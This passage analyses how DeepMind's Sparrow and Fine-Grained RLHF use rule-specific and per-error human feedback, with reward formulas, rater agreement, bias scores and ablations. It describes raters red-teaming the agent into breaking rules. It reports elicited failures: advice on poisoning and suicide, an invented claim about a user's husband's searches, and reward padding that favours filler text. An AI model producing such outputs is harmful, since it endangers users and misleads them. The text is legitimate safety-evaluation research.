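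Such checks matter more for rule judgements than for preferences. Careless choices between replies largely cancel out, but a rater who thinks the medical rule forbids any mention of medicine will make the same mistake in every conversation about health. If many raters share this misreading, the reward model will learn it as the rule.

However, comprehension checks can't correct for a narrow pool of raters. British graduates may agree about what counts as an insult and still differ from most of the people who would use the agent. Google's raters for LaMDA all came from the United States, and people aged 25 to 34 were over-represented. Thoppilan and colleagues acknowledged that these raters might not reflect LaMDA's users. DeepMind said that it would need further work to get similar results in other languages and cultures.

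Probing also exposes raters to the material that the rules forbid. A person assigned the rule on hateful comments has to try to elicit them and then read them closely enough to judge them. DeepMind limited how much of this work raters did on the most sensitive rules, and it surveyed them about their well-being. In one survey, 12 of 533 respondents (2.3%) reported more harm than in similar tasks, and in another, 13 of 209 (6.2%) did.

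These shares are small, but raters were asked to compare the task with similar ones, some of which may also be unpleasant. A rater who found them equally distressing would not be counted in either figure. Raters who disliked the task enough to leave early may also be missing. The limits were also a drawback for training the agent, because they restricted the data on the rules whose violation hurts people most.

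### The rule reward model

DeepMind fine-tuned another copy of Chinchilla to turn the verdicts into a training signal. The model's input is the conversation, the text of one rule, and then a question about whether the agent broke that rule, and its output is yes or no. DeepMind therefore had to convert the five-point verdicts into two classes for training.

The researchers could compare the probabilities that the model assigned to "yes" and "no" as the next token, without having it write out an answer. If "yes" has a probability of 0.12 and "no" has 0.48, the estimated probability of a violation is 0.12/(0.12 + 0.48), or 0.20. The estimated probability that the agent followed the rule is 0.80.

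LaMDA had judged its own replies in much the same way. Given a conversation and a reply followed by the word "unsafe", it predicted whether a 0 or a 1 came next. Sparrow's model is given a whole rule instead of that word. One model can therefore cover all 23 rules, and what it learns about veiled hostility from conversations on insults, for example, can help it judge threats. Developers can also try a newly worded rule without building a new model, although the model's judgements on that rule may be poor until raters have supplied examples.

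The price is computation. To check eight candidate replies against 23 rules, the model has to answer 184 questions before the user sees anything.

### Choosing among replies, and how averaging dilutes a violation

Sparrow used the reward models in two ways, for reranking and for reinforcement learning. In reranking, typically among eight sampled replies, the winner is the one with the highest value of

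$$\frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{\bar r}}\times\left(q_1\,q_2\cdots q_n\right)^{1/n}.$$

Here $r$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar r$ is the average preference score of the replies sampled at that turn, and $q_i$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$. The fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater would prefer this reply to one with an average score, so it equals 0.5 when $r = \bar r$. The other factor is the geometric mean of the $n$ rule probabilities.

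An invented example shows how the formula handles a serious violation. Reply A gives a user the medicine and the dose they asked for. Its preference score is 1.0 above the average, so its preference term is 0.73, but the rule model gives it only a 0.2 chance of having followed the medical rule. Reply B is more cautious and a little dull. Its preference score is 0.2 above the average, so its preference term is 0.55. All other rule probabilities for both replies are 0.95.

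| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference term | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| Rule term with 3 rules | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| **Total with 3 rules** | **0.41** | **0.52** |
| Rule term with 23 rules | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| **Total with 23 rules** | **0.65** | **0.52** |

The cautious reply wins with three rules, but the medical advice (reply A) wins with 23. The 20 added rules do not distinguish between the replies, so they only reduce the weight of the one rule that does. The result changes between five rules and six. With 23 rules, reply A would win by 0.57 to 0.52 even if the model were 99% sure of the violation.

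Removing the root would fix this fault. The 22 rules on which the replies are equal would then multiply both totals by the same amount, so B would win however many such rules there were. But a plain product exaggerates small differences. A reply with 0.90 on all 23 rules would get less than a third of the rule score of a reply with 0.95 on all of them, and a difference of 0.05 per rule may just be error in the model. The root also keeps the rule term on the same scale when developers add or remove rules, so they don't have to rebalance it against preference each time.

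LaMDA's threshold avoids both problems. With a cut-off of 0.5 on each rule, reply A would be removed before the remaining replies were compared for usefulness. A threshold has its own drawbacks, because it rejects a reply at 0.49 but accepts one at 0.51, and it may leave no reply to show. It still has an advantage for the rules that matter most, since charm or detail can't make up for a violation. The choice between a threshold and a geometric mean will matter more if the method scales to many more rules, as Irving hopes. With 100 rules, a single probability of 0.2 among values of 0.95 would lower the geometric mean only from 0.95 to about 0.94.

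### Training the agent on both rewards

For reinforcement learning, DeepMind added the scores instead of multiplying them:

$$R=r+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i-\text{penalties}.$$

The penalties discourage long replies and replies in an invalid format, and the usual KL penalty also applies. The reward uses an ordinary average of the rule probabilities, so the dilution is at least as strong here. When one probability out of 23 falls from 0.95 to 0.2, the reward falls by 0.75/23, or about 0.03. In the example, A's preference score exceeds B's by 0.8, so reply A would earn the higher reward with 23 rules and also with three, where the violation lowers its reward by 0.25.

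The rule term can still change the agent's behaviour. Raters find many pairs of replies about equally attractive, and for those pairs even a small difference in the rule average determines which reply training favours. Over many updates, this can add up to consistent behaviour. The term has the least effect when the user wants a reply that breaks a rule.

DeepMind trained Sparrow on one reply at a time, each continuing an existing conversation. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot* lists three sources for these conversations: questions from ELI5 (a dataset from an internet forum where people ask for simple explanations), raters' conversations with earlier versions of Sparrow, and dialogues that earlier versions had generated. Because the raters' conversations were included, attacks that had worked on an old version could be used to train the next one. DeepMind then sent the improved agent back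 to the raters, who had to find new weaknesses.

### Fewer violations under probing

Raters who tried to make the trained Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations. DeepMind said its original dialogue model broke rules roughly three times as often. *Google's Rule-Respecting Chatbot* puts the original model's rate at 20%, which is two and a half times as high.

The 8% figure is most useful for comparing agents that faced the same kind of rater. It does not estimate how often Sparrow would break a rule in ordinary use, where few people try to make it do so. A determined attacker might also succeed more often, because the figure depends on the skill and patience of paid raters who had one conversation each.

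For that purpose, live probing has an advantage over Google's test of LaMDA. Thoppilan and colleagues held out 1,166 of their adversarial dialogues and had each new model reply to them. This allows a clean comparison because every model faces the same provocations, but the people who wrote them were reacting to an earlier model. Unlike Sparrow's raters, they could not notice that the new model deflected insults well and try flattery instead.

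Sparrow did not get its lower violation rate by refusing to answer, though an agent can avoid violations that way. Raters preferred Sparrow to the baselines. When they asked factual questions, they judged its answers plausible and supported by the evidence 78% of the time, compared with 61% for the baseline.

An ablation, in which the researchers removed parts of the reward and trained again, showed that the improvement came from the rule reward. Training on the preference reward alone raised the rate of rule violations, and adding the rule reward reversed the effect. A likely reason for the increase is the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness that Bai and colleagues had found. People in ordinary conversation tend to like specific advice, confident opinions and a friendly, human manner, and Sparrow's rules restrict all of these.

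This is good evidence that the rule judgements contained something that Sparrow's preference ratings lacked, but weaker evidence that the form of the question made the difference. The preference ratings came largely from natural conversations and the rule judgements from hostile ones, so the agent trained on preferences alone had also been trained on far fewer human judgements of replies to hostile users. To separate the effect of the question from that of the conversations, DeepMind would have needed a third dataset, in which raters probed the agent and then chose the better of two replies. Anthropic's early trials had used a similar task, and some raters had found it confusing.

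### The rules that did not improve

The 8% is an average, and rates varied widely between rules. Sparrow did little better than the baseline on five of them: stereotypes, medical advice, legal advice, insults and microaggressions (slights that may not look hostile out of context).

One explanation Glaese and colleagues offer is that the rule reward model had too little data. This is plausible for stereotypes, insults and microaggressions, where DeepMind had reason to limit probing. It fits the other two rules, on medical and legal advice, badly. They report more than 1,000 ratings for each of these, whereas dividing the 14,576 dialogues evenly among 23 rules would have given each about 634.

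A classifier needs examples of violations as well as of good behaviour, and 1,000 ratings might include few violations, so the number of ratings is not quite the right measure. These two rules may also need more data than most, because it is harder to distinguish explaining how tenancy law works from telling a tenant what to do than it is to recognise a threat.

But other causes seem at least as likely. Web search helps an agent to break these rules, since a page about ibuprofen usually contains a dose and an agent that has just read the page will tend to repeat it. The reply then comes with a source, which raters in the preference task had reason to reward. The preference model therefore gives higher scores to specific medical and legal answers than to threats, which hardly anyone wants. Because Sparrow's reward averages over the rules, each rule has a weight of only one twenty-third, and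 this makes the reward least able to stop violations that raters like, such as medical advice.

DeepMind could have tested this by training an agent on the same data with a much heavier weight on the medical rule. If violations had fallen, the problem would have been how the scores were combined. If they hadn't, the rule reward model would have been the more likely cause, and the remedy would have been more ratings or a clearer rule.

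### A bias that no single conversation reveals

As Sparrow learned to follow most of its rules, it became slightly more biased on two tests of social stereotypes. Winogender measures whether a model's reading of a pronoun depends on the gender usually associated with a job. Its sentences contain a pronoun that could refer to someone with a named occupation, such as a nurse, or to another person. In the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), the model reads about two people and must answer which one did something. In the ambiguous questions, the text does not contain the answer, so the right response is that one can't tell.

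| Test | Baseline | Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 0.05 | 0.10 |

*Bias scores. A score of 0 means no lean towards or against the stereotype, and 1 means that every answer reinforces it.*

These scores are small on a scale from −1 to 1. If every answer either fit the stereotype or went against it, a score of 0.10 would mean that 55% of answers fit it, and a score of 0.06 would mean that 53% did. But the scores rose on both tests, even though the agent's rules explicitly forbid stereotypes.

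The probing task could not have caught this. Suppose a user asks for a short story about a nurse, and the agent makes the nurse a woman. A rater checking the rule on stereotypes will correctly find no violation, since many nurses are women. If the agent makes the nurse a woman in 95 stories out of 100, it has a strong bias, yet each of the 95 verdicts of "followed" is correct. The bias is visible only in the proportions, which a rater reading one conversation cannot see. Even someone who collected the answers would need about 400 of them for a 55 to 45 split to be two standard errors from an even one.

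Collecting more rule judgements of the same kind or using better raters would therefore not help. The reward model has the same limitation because it also scores one conversation at a time. To measure such a bias, researchers have to ask the same question many times, or change the people mentioned in it and compare the answers, as Winogender and BBQ do.

It is less clear why training made the bias worse. Reinforcement learning can magnify a tiny advantage. Under the formula that Shapira and colleagues derived for a fully optimised agent, a reward difference of only 0.016 would move a 53 to 47 split to 55 to 45 when the KL weight is 0.2. No rater would notice so slight a preference for the more familiar story, but a reward model could learn it from thousands of choices. The general reward for being helpful may also have contributed on ambiguous questions, if it taught the agent to name somebody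 when it should have said that it couldn't tell.

DeepMind never released Sparrow to the public. Irving told VentureBeat that the company held it back because the model had "a lot of biases and flaws of other types".

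## Sparrow's comparison of specific rules with one general rule

Sparrow's training results don't show whether narrow questions are better than broad ones, because the rule judgements also came from more hostile conversations than the preference ratings. DeepMind compared the two kinds of question in a separate experiment in which every rater tried to make the agent break a rule. Some raters were given one specific rule, such as the ban on threats. The others were given a general rule that DeepMind wrote for the experiment: "Do not make statements that could be considered harmful", whether to the user or otherwise.

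### The conversations and the second round of judging

Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations with the prompted version of Chinchilla. Raters probed a specific rule in 538 of them and the general rule in 540. Raters probing the general rule also saw the specific harm rules, listed as examples of harm. The researchers gave the agent a less safe prompt in a random share of the conversations to make violations easier to find.

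Other raters then judged every conversation against all 23 rules, including the general rule, with two raters for each rule. This was a more neutral test than DeepMind's usual procedure, in which the person who probed the agent also judged the result. It was also labour-intensive. Each conversation needed 46 verdicts, and because no rater judged more than five rules on one conversation, these had to come from at least ten people.

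### Directing raters to neglected rules

Raters assigned a specific rule were more likely to get the agent to break that rule than raters in the general group were. The difference was particularly large for financial advice. People looking for harm seem not to think of investment tips, even when their instructions mention them.

Some difference was inevitable, because a rater in the general group could pursue any harm on the list, so any given rule would go untested in most of those conversations. The comparison shows that developers can fill gaps in their data by assigning rules, and that merely listing the rules is not enough. It doesn't show that specific rules help people find more violations in total, which would require comparing how many conversations in each group contained a violation of any rule. The rates for single rules are also rough. If the 538 conversations were spread evenly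 over 18 specific rules, each rule would have about 30, and a violation rate of 30% measured on 30 conversations has a standard error of about 8 percentage points.

### Agreement on specific and general harm

To compare agreement, the researchers reduced each verdict to "broken" or "followed" and discarded the "unsure" ones. They then combined the verdicts on the specific rules into a single verdict on whether the agent had broken any of them. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.59) for this combined verdict and 0.37 (0.29 to 0.46) for the general rule on the same conversations. Raters therefore disagreed 47% as often as chance would predict on the combined verdict and 63% as often on the general rule.

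Merging complicates this comparison because it can raise or lower agreement. Since nobody judged more than five rules, a merged answer presumably combines the verdicts of several people, while an answer on the general rule comes from one. Suppose an abusive reply breaks three overlapping rules, on insults, harassment and attacks on someone's identity, and a rater has an 80% chance of noticing each violation. Two raters who each answer one question will agree on 68% of such replies, while two panels that each have three independent chances to notice a violation will agree on 98%. But merging lowers agreement on harmless conversations. If raters wrongly report a violation on 2% of questions, two people with one question each will disagree on about 4% of these conversations, while two panels with 18 questions each will disagree on about 42%. The 0.53 therefore doesn't measure how well two people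 agree about a specific rule.

Agreement varied by rule. It was middling on the general rule and low on some subtle rules, such as the one on microaggressions. That rule covers a narrow subject, but deciding whether a remark subtly conveys bias against a marginalised group may take as much interpretation as deciding whether it is harmful. Glaese and colleagues suggest that better instructions, more training or a debate about the case might help.

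In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), a study of automated marking, human raters tended to disagree on most of the separate criteria for students' economics answers but agreed more on overall performance. This may be because disagreements partly cancel when the scores are added. Agreement on the overall score may be enough for a teacher who needs one grade, but a developer who wants to train on each rule separately needs raters to agree about whether each rule was broken.

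Even perfect agreement would not show that raters had applied a rule correctly, since they might all misread it in the same way. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer wording brings judges closer to experts as well as to one another. Five language models served as judges and scored news summaries against written criteria, and one of them, Claude Opus 5.5, also rewrote the clauses that had caused the most disagreement. Agreement among the judges (alpha) rose by 0.069, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On two other datasets, neither kind of agreement improved by the standards the researchers had set in advance. Human raters may respond differently to clearer rules, but DeepMind's comparison measured only agreement among its raters.

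### Two classifiers trained on the same conversations

DeepMind also tested whether separate judgements on each rule made better training data. The researchers took the 538 conversations in which raters had probed specific rules and used 70% for training and 30% for testing. They counted a rule as broken if either of two raters said it was.

One classifier was a rule reward model like Sparrow's. The researchers used the model's highest estimate across all the rules to decide whether the agent had broken any of them. The other classifier received only the conversation and was trained to predict a single label, "unsafe" if the agent had broken any rule.

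| Training data | Classifier given each rule | Classifier given no rule |
|---|---|---|
| All training conversations | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Half of them | 0.81 | 0.69 |

*AUC for detecting whether the agent broke any rule.*

The classifier trained on specific rules did better with half the conversations than the general classifier did with all of them. This is useful when collecting conversations exposes people to abuse, but it doesn't save raters work. People had to label each conversation separately for every rule to train the first classifier, while the general one needed only one label per conversation.

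Both classifiers learned from raters' judgements on the specific rules, not from their answers to the general question. The experiment therefore compares two ways of using narrow judgements after collecting them. It supports asking narrow questions only indirectly, because a developer who asks only whether a conversation was harmful won't have the judgements needed to train the better classifier.

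The training methods differed too. The rule classifier was trained to answer a question in ordinary language (a form of instruction tuning), so it could draw on what Chinchilla had already learned about threats or legal advice. The general classifier used a linear head, a new final layer like that of a preference reward model, and this layer had to learn what "unsafe" meant from the labels. The researchers tried the same range of training settings for both. To separate the benefit of the rules from that of the question format, they would also have needed a classifier that answered in words whether the conversation was harmful.

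The test set had only about 160 conversations. If half of them contained violations, each AUC would have a standard error of 0.03 to 0.04, and the gap of 0.08 would be roughly two standard errors. The gap was larger with half the training data, but that result comes from the same test conversations, so it is not independent confirmation.

The test also can't show whether the classifier distinguished one rule from another. A classifier that ignored the wording of the rules and reacted to anything unpleasant could still do well at detecting whether the agent had broken any of them. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) reports this kind of failure in four newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model judged texts separately for offensive wording, harmful intent and usable instructions. A message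 asking how to kill someone and escape punishment shows harmful intent but contains no instructions, yet Llama 3.1 70B flagged it for both.

In a dataset of real conversations with AI, Zhang and colleagues' models got both verdicts right in only 6% to 17% of the cases where intent and instructions called for opposite verdicts. On three other datasets, they got both right in 22% to 53% of such cases, while random answers would get both right 25% of the time. The reference verdicts came from another model's scores, but on a sample of 200 texts they matched the majority of five human raters 84% of the time for intent and 98% for instructions. These models were given the criteria only in a prompt, whereas Sparrow's rule model had trained on thousands of verdicts about particular rules and may have learned to separate the rules better. If it hadn't, giving each rule its own weight would be of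 little use.

A good AUC in this test also doesn't guarantee an effective reward. The researchers used the highest probability of a violation across the rules, but Sparrow's training averages over the rules, which dilutes a single clear violation.

### Harms that no specific rule covered

One advantage of the general rule was that raters who used it found harms that DeepMind had not listed. The researchers found 31 conversations in which the original rater had reported general harm but the two later raters had not both found a violation of the same specific rule. They added five in which the original rater had reported no harm but both later raters had found general harm without agreeing on a specific violation. One of the researchers read all 36 and confirmed new harms in 19.

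Glaese and colleagues say they searched 566 conversations in total, although they describe the general group as having 540. New harms appeared in about 3.4% of conversations using the first figure, or 3.5% using the second. The conversations with new harms included some of the most dangerous replies in the experiment. In five cases the agent gave advice on killing or poisoning people, in three it gave advice on suicide, and in two it failed to refer a suicidal person to a helpline. It also told a user what her husband had supposedly been searching for on Google, though it had no access to his searches. Other cases were minor, such as saying that "some people look funny". The published list adds up to 20 harms, perhaps because one conversation contained two.

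DeepMind chose its rules to test a method and did not aim for a complete set. Even so, an agent could have followed every specific rule and still helped a poisoner. Some of the 19 cases may be violations of the specific rules that the later raters missed. One involved racially motivated slander, which the rule on identity attacks should cover. But the true number could also be higher, because the search excluded any conversation that both raters had marked as breaking a listed rule, even if it also contained a new harm.

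Developers can therefore use the general rule to find candidates for new specific rules. After reading the conversations about poison, they could write a rule against helping someone injure another person, then ask raters to probe it. They would keep using the general rule to find whatever the longer list still omitted.

When a language model is the judge, one general principle can replace more of the specific rules. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, had a model choose between pairs of replies according to what was best for humanity. They trained a reward model on its choices and compared it with one trained on principles against five specific traits, such as a stated desire for power or for self-preservation. The general reward model was only slightly worse at rejecting replies that showed these traits, and it detected ordinary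 harmfulness better than a reward model trained on human ratings. Human raters found an agent trained with the general reward model almost as harmless as one trained on principles directly targeting harmful behaviour. The general principle worked for the largest models, but more specific principles still gave finer control over particular harms.

These results are consistent with DeepMind's. Raters with different ideas of harm disagree about a general rule, but a single model applies its own idea throughout, so specific rules have less disagreement to reduce. But nobody has written down the model's idea of harm. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a short principle leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, adds that a model may apply such a vague principle unpredictably, and that any bias it takes from the training data is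 hard to detect before release.

### How specific a rule should be

Almost any rule can be split. A ban on medical advice could become separate bans on diagnosing illnesses, recommending doses and telling people to stop treatment. Glaese and colleagues expect narrower rules to be easier to apply, but they note that a person can keep only a handful in mind at once. Under their limit of five rules per rater, checking one conversation against every rule would take five people for 23 rules, 20 for 100 rules and 200 for 1,000. Assigning one rule per conversation keeps the task simple but leaves the other rules unchecked.

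The Sparrow paper leaves the question of how detailed rules should be to future experiments with people. Its comparison covers only two levels of detail, a single broad rule and a list of narrow ones. It doesn't test a set of, say, six rules of medium breadth, which two people could judge in full.

Later studies suggest that the answer depends on what raters are judging. In *CQA-Eval*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) had six physicians assess 300 answers to patients' questions, some as whole answers and some sentence by sentence. The criteria were the same for both, so the study tests the effect of how much text raters judge at once, not how broad the rule is.

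| Criterion | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Medically correct | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Relevant to the question | 0.71 | 0.32 |

*Agreement between physicians, on a three-point scale (Randolph's kappa).*

A physician can check a factual claim by itself, but often needs the whole answer to tell whether a sentence is relevant. Judging six sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for judging the answer as a whole. Judging only three sentences took about as long as judging the whole answer, and the ratings correlated strongly with those from six.

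The 0.90 for correctness probably overstates the benefit. Randolph's kappa corrects for chance as if random verdicts were spread evenly over the available options, but the physicians rated nearly every sentence correct. Two people who each marked a random 97% of sentences correct would score about 0.91. Agreement on whether an answer told the patient about risks was low under both methods, and the size of any improvement depended on how the researchers combined the sentences. To judge that criterion, physicians have to notice that something is missing, as DeepMind's raters had to when the agent failed to mention a helpline.

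Very fine categories can also be too hard to tell apart. *How Fine-Grained Should a RAG Benchmark Be?* (2026), a study of tests for systems that look up documents before answering, had two people check the detailed categories assigned to 60 questions. Agreement was 28.6%, compared with 12.5% expected by chance, even when a match on the broader parent category counted as correct. Choosing among many categories is harder than answering yes or no about one rule, but developers face the same problem when they must decide which of several overlapping rules a reply has broken.

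Splitting a judgement into separate qualities also doesn't reliably bring models' scores closer to people's. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared overall scores with scores for separate qualities, such as organisation and sentence fluency. On one essay task, GPT-4o's rank correlation with human raters was 0.44 for the overall score and between 0.36 and 0.50 for the separate qualities. For Llama 3.1 70B, it was 0.58 overall and between 0.49 and 0.56 for the separate qualities. Adding context and three sample essays to the instructions for the separate qualities raised GPT-4o's correlations to between 0.47 and 0.55 but slightly lowered most of Llama's.

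## Fine-Grained RLHF: marking each error in an answer

Sparrow's raters gave one verdict per rule on a whole conversation, so the reward did not identify the sentence at fault. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked raters to highlight the faulty words and say what was wrong with them. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of error and gave the language model rewards partway through an answer. They called this method Fine-Grained RLHF. The same raters also gave preferences between whole answers, so the study can compare the two kinds of feedback at the same collection cost.

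### Three kinds of error

The questions came from ASQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions. For example, "Who was prime minister of Canada in 1920?" has two answers because Arthur Meighen took over from Robert Borden that July. The researchers supplied Wikipedia passages containing the relevant facts, so the model had to select and summarise information instead of recalling it. They used T5-large, a model with about 770 million parameters, and first trained it on 1,000 answers written by people. Raters then marked one of its answers to each of about 2,850 other training questions.

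Raters had to highlight as few words as possible and put only one piece of information in each span. When a statement contradicted the passages, they also entered the sentence it contradicted. They couldn't highlight missing text, so for incomplete answers they listed the passage sentences the model should have used. Finally, they corrected the answer with as few changes as they could.

| Error | Unit scored | Agreement between two raters |
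|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text | Sub-sentence | 83% |
| Wrong or unverifiable fact | Sentence | 92% |
| Missing information | Whole answer | 85% |

The agreement figures come from 300 examples that two raters marked independently. The raters seldom highlighted exactly the same words. If an answer stated that Meighen stayed in office until 1926, one rater might highlight the date and another the whole clause, although both had found the same mistake. The researchers therefore ignored the exact boundaries and recorded only whether each sentence contained a factual error and whether each sub-sentence, the text between commas or semicolons, contained irrelevant material.

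These percentages don't correct for chance. Raters found 75% of answers incomplete, so two people guessing at that rate would agree 62.5% of the time. Agreement of 85% therefore corresponds to a kappa of 0.60. About 48% of sub-sentences in the training data contained irrelevant or repetitive text, which gives a kappa of roughly 0.66 for that judgement. Both estimates assume the 300 examples were typical. Wu and colleagues say raters agreed more on each kind of error than on preferences because the definitions were more concrete.

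People still find it hard to agree on exactly where an error starts and ends. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), people who marked errors in translations reached an overlap of at most 0.51 on F1, a measure that is 1 when two people mark identical text and 0 when their marks never overlap.

### Six minutes of marking or six minutes of comparing

For the preference ratings, the researchers sampled four answers to each question and asked which was better in each of the six possible pairs. Raters had to consider every error they could find, but did not mark them. They called roughly one pair in eight a tie, which left 14,981 comparisons with a preferred answer.

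Fifteen raters, chosen with a five-question test, did both tasks. Each task took about six minutes per question and paid about $1.65. Writing a full answer by hand took about 15 minutes.

In six minutes, a rater could either compare four answers or mark and correct one, so marking took about four times as long per answer. A developer with a fixed budget could still cover the same number of questions either way. In both tasks, raters also had a human-written answer to show them how the question was interpreted in ASQA, and this may have shortened the work.

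### Rewards inside the answer

Two of the reward models give each unit of text +1 if they predict no error and −1 if they predict one. The completeness model learned from pairs of answers to give a whole answer a single score. To make those pairs, the researchers identified which passage sentences the rater's corrected answer and four newly sampled answers had each drawn on. In each pair, they treated the answer that shared more of these sentences with the corrected answer as the more complete one.

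Training places each score on the last token of the text it covers:

$$r_t=\sum_{k=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{L_k}\mathbb{1}(t=T_j^k)\,w_k R_k(x,y,j)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward for token $t$, $R_k(x,y,j)$ is the score that reward model $k$ gives to segment $j$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that model. The number of segments is $L_k$, and $T_j^k$ is the position where segment $j$ ends. The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 at that position and 0 elsewhere. The last term is the usual KL penalty, applied to each token $a_t$ given the text $s_t$ before it.

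The researchers used weights of 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness. Suppose the model answers the question about Canada in three sentences, and the completeness model scores the whole answer 0.4. The table leaves out the KL penalty.

| Text | Relevance | Facts | Completeness | Reward at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robert Borden was prime minister until July 1920. | +0.3 | +0.5 | | +0.80 |
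| Arthur Meighen succeeded him, | +0.3 | | | +0.30 |
| and he stayed in office until 1926. | +0.3 | −0.5 | | −0.20 |
| Borden was born in Nova Scotia. | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.12 | +0.32 |

Fine-Grained RLHF gives the model a negative reward right after the false date, whereas preference training would place a single score on the final token. The date is false because Meighen lost office in 1921 and returned only briefly in 1926. The learning algorithm also passes part of each reward back to earlier tokens. In the researchers' best settings, that share shrank by at least 5% per token, so it halved within about 14 tokens. The penalty falls mostly on the sentence with the mistake, but some of it also reaches the correct statement that Meighen succeeded Borden.

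Because the rewards add up over the answer, they can favour padding. The sentence about Borden's birthplace loses 0.3 for irrelevance but gains 0.5 for being true, so it raises the answer's score by 0.2 before completeness is counted. *Thomson* (2026) describes a training method for research reports that uses an average instead. A judge model labels every sentence as material to the advice, as supporting or as non-essential, and the reward is the mean weight of the labels, so a non-essential sentence lowers the score.

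### Testing the placement by itself

The question-answering experiment changed both what raters judged and where the rewards fell. A second experiment, on toxic language, changed only where the rewards fell. Both versions trained GPT-2 with scores from Perspective, a toxicity classifier built on millions of human labels. One gave a single reward at the end of the text, equal to 1 minus its toxicity. The other scored the text after every sentence and rewarded any fall in toxicity since the previous sentence.

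If toxicity is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 after three successive sentences, the sentence rewards are −0.1, −0.5 and +0.1. They add up to −0.5, which is 1 less than the single reward of 0.5. The difference is always 1 if an empty text counts as having no toxicity, so both versions favour the same texts. But only the sentence rewards show that the second sentence added most of the toxicity.

The researchers scored the toxicity of four samples for each prompt, took the highest score and averaged it over the prompts. This average was 0.192 for the original GPT-2, 0.130 after training with the single reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. The model trained with sentence rewards also learned faster and wrote more fluent text. Some of its advantage may come from the settings, because the researchers tuned each version separately and chose a KL weight of 0.1 for sentence rewards and 0.3 for the single reward.

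### Fewer errors, but a narrow gain overall

In the main test, the raters judged answers to 200 new questions. The model trained on marked errors made fewer factual errors than the one trained on preferences, and it wrote less irrelevant or repetitive text. Preference training also greatly reduced factual errors, but it made irrelevance and repetition worse than before reinforcement learning. The raters found the answer from the model trained on marked errors more complete in 19.5% of cases and the answer from the preference-trained model more complete in 9.5%. The other 71% were ties.

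Raters compared whole answers to 200 questions and judged the model trained on marked errors better on 61 (30.5%), worse on 49 (24.5%) and tied on 90 (45%). Two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large more than a quarter of the time, so the result doesn't establish an overall improvement. The difference in completeness, 39 wins against 19, is much less likely to be due to chance.

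The error counts favour training on marked errors because they use the same definitions and raters as the error models' training data, while the overall verdict favours preference training, which targets that judgement directly. Even a draw on the overall verdict is therefore a respectable result for marked errors, but it also means that removing more of the listed errors did not clearly make the answers more attractive.

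Some of the difference may come from a weak preference reward model. It predicted raters' choices only 57.2% of the time, slightly better than chance and well below Anthropic's early reward models, which had more data. The completeness model chose correctly in 70.9% of pairs, but Wu and colleagues had computed those pairs from overlap with the passages, and a model can learn a consistent formula more easily than the choices of 15 people. The gap therefore overstates how much clearer the narrow question was to raters, though Wu and colleagues take it as support for their view that overall judgements of long answers are more ambiguous and subjective.

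The other two reward models were also often wrong. The factual model was right about 77.8% of sentences, but about 68% of the sentences in its training data had no errors, so always predicting "no error" would have done fairly well. It was least accurate when an answer paraphrased a passage instead of copying it. The relevance model was right 69.6% of the time, and most of its mistakes concerned background information that some readers would want and others would not.

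### How the rewards compete

The researchers varied the weight on relevance and then, in other runs, removed each reward in turn.

| Rewards used in training | Relevant sub-sentences | Sentences without factual errors | Completeness score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance weight 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.23 | 75 |
| Relevance weight 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.14 | 99 |
| Relevance weight 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.24 | 110 |
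| All three rewards | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| No factual reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

*Scores assigned by the reward models. The first three rows use test questions and the others use development questions.*

A heavier weight on relevance produced short answers that left things out and contained more factual errors. With a lighter weight, the model wrote long answers that copied more from the passages and so made fewer factual errors. This fits the reward for padding, which rises as the relevance weight falls. A true but irrelevant sentence without a comma earns 0.1 at a relevance weight of 0.4, 0.3 at a weight of 0.2, and the full 0.5 with no relevance reward. Without that reward, the model copied so much that its answers grew by three-quarters.

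Without the factual reward, the model stopped relying on the passages. When asked how much it cost to raise the cruise ship Costa Concordia, it answered about $2 billion. The passage gave that figure for the whole disaster, including compensation and scrapping. The answer was wrong, but it was short and direct, so the relevance model found nothing to penalise.

The rewards also support one another, since removing any of the three lowered the share of sentences without factual errors, even when the factual reward stayed. A developer can't avoid the trade-off by rewarding only the most important quality. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), which trains models that reason at length before answering, reports unintended results from rewarding factual accuracy alone. Even a reward that also counts detail can rise when the answers become less relevant.

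### What the experiment depended on

T5-large was small even in 2023, and many of its errors were crude, such as repeating a sentence or attaching the wrong name to a date. ChatGPT's answers to the same questions were mostly concise and factual but lacked the background needed to clear up the ambiguity. A stronger model would need a different list of errors and different weights for them.

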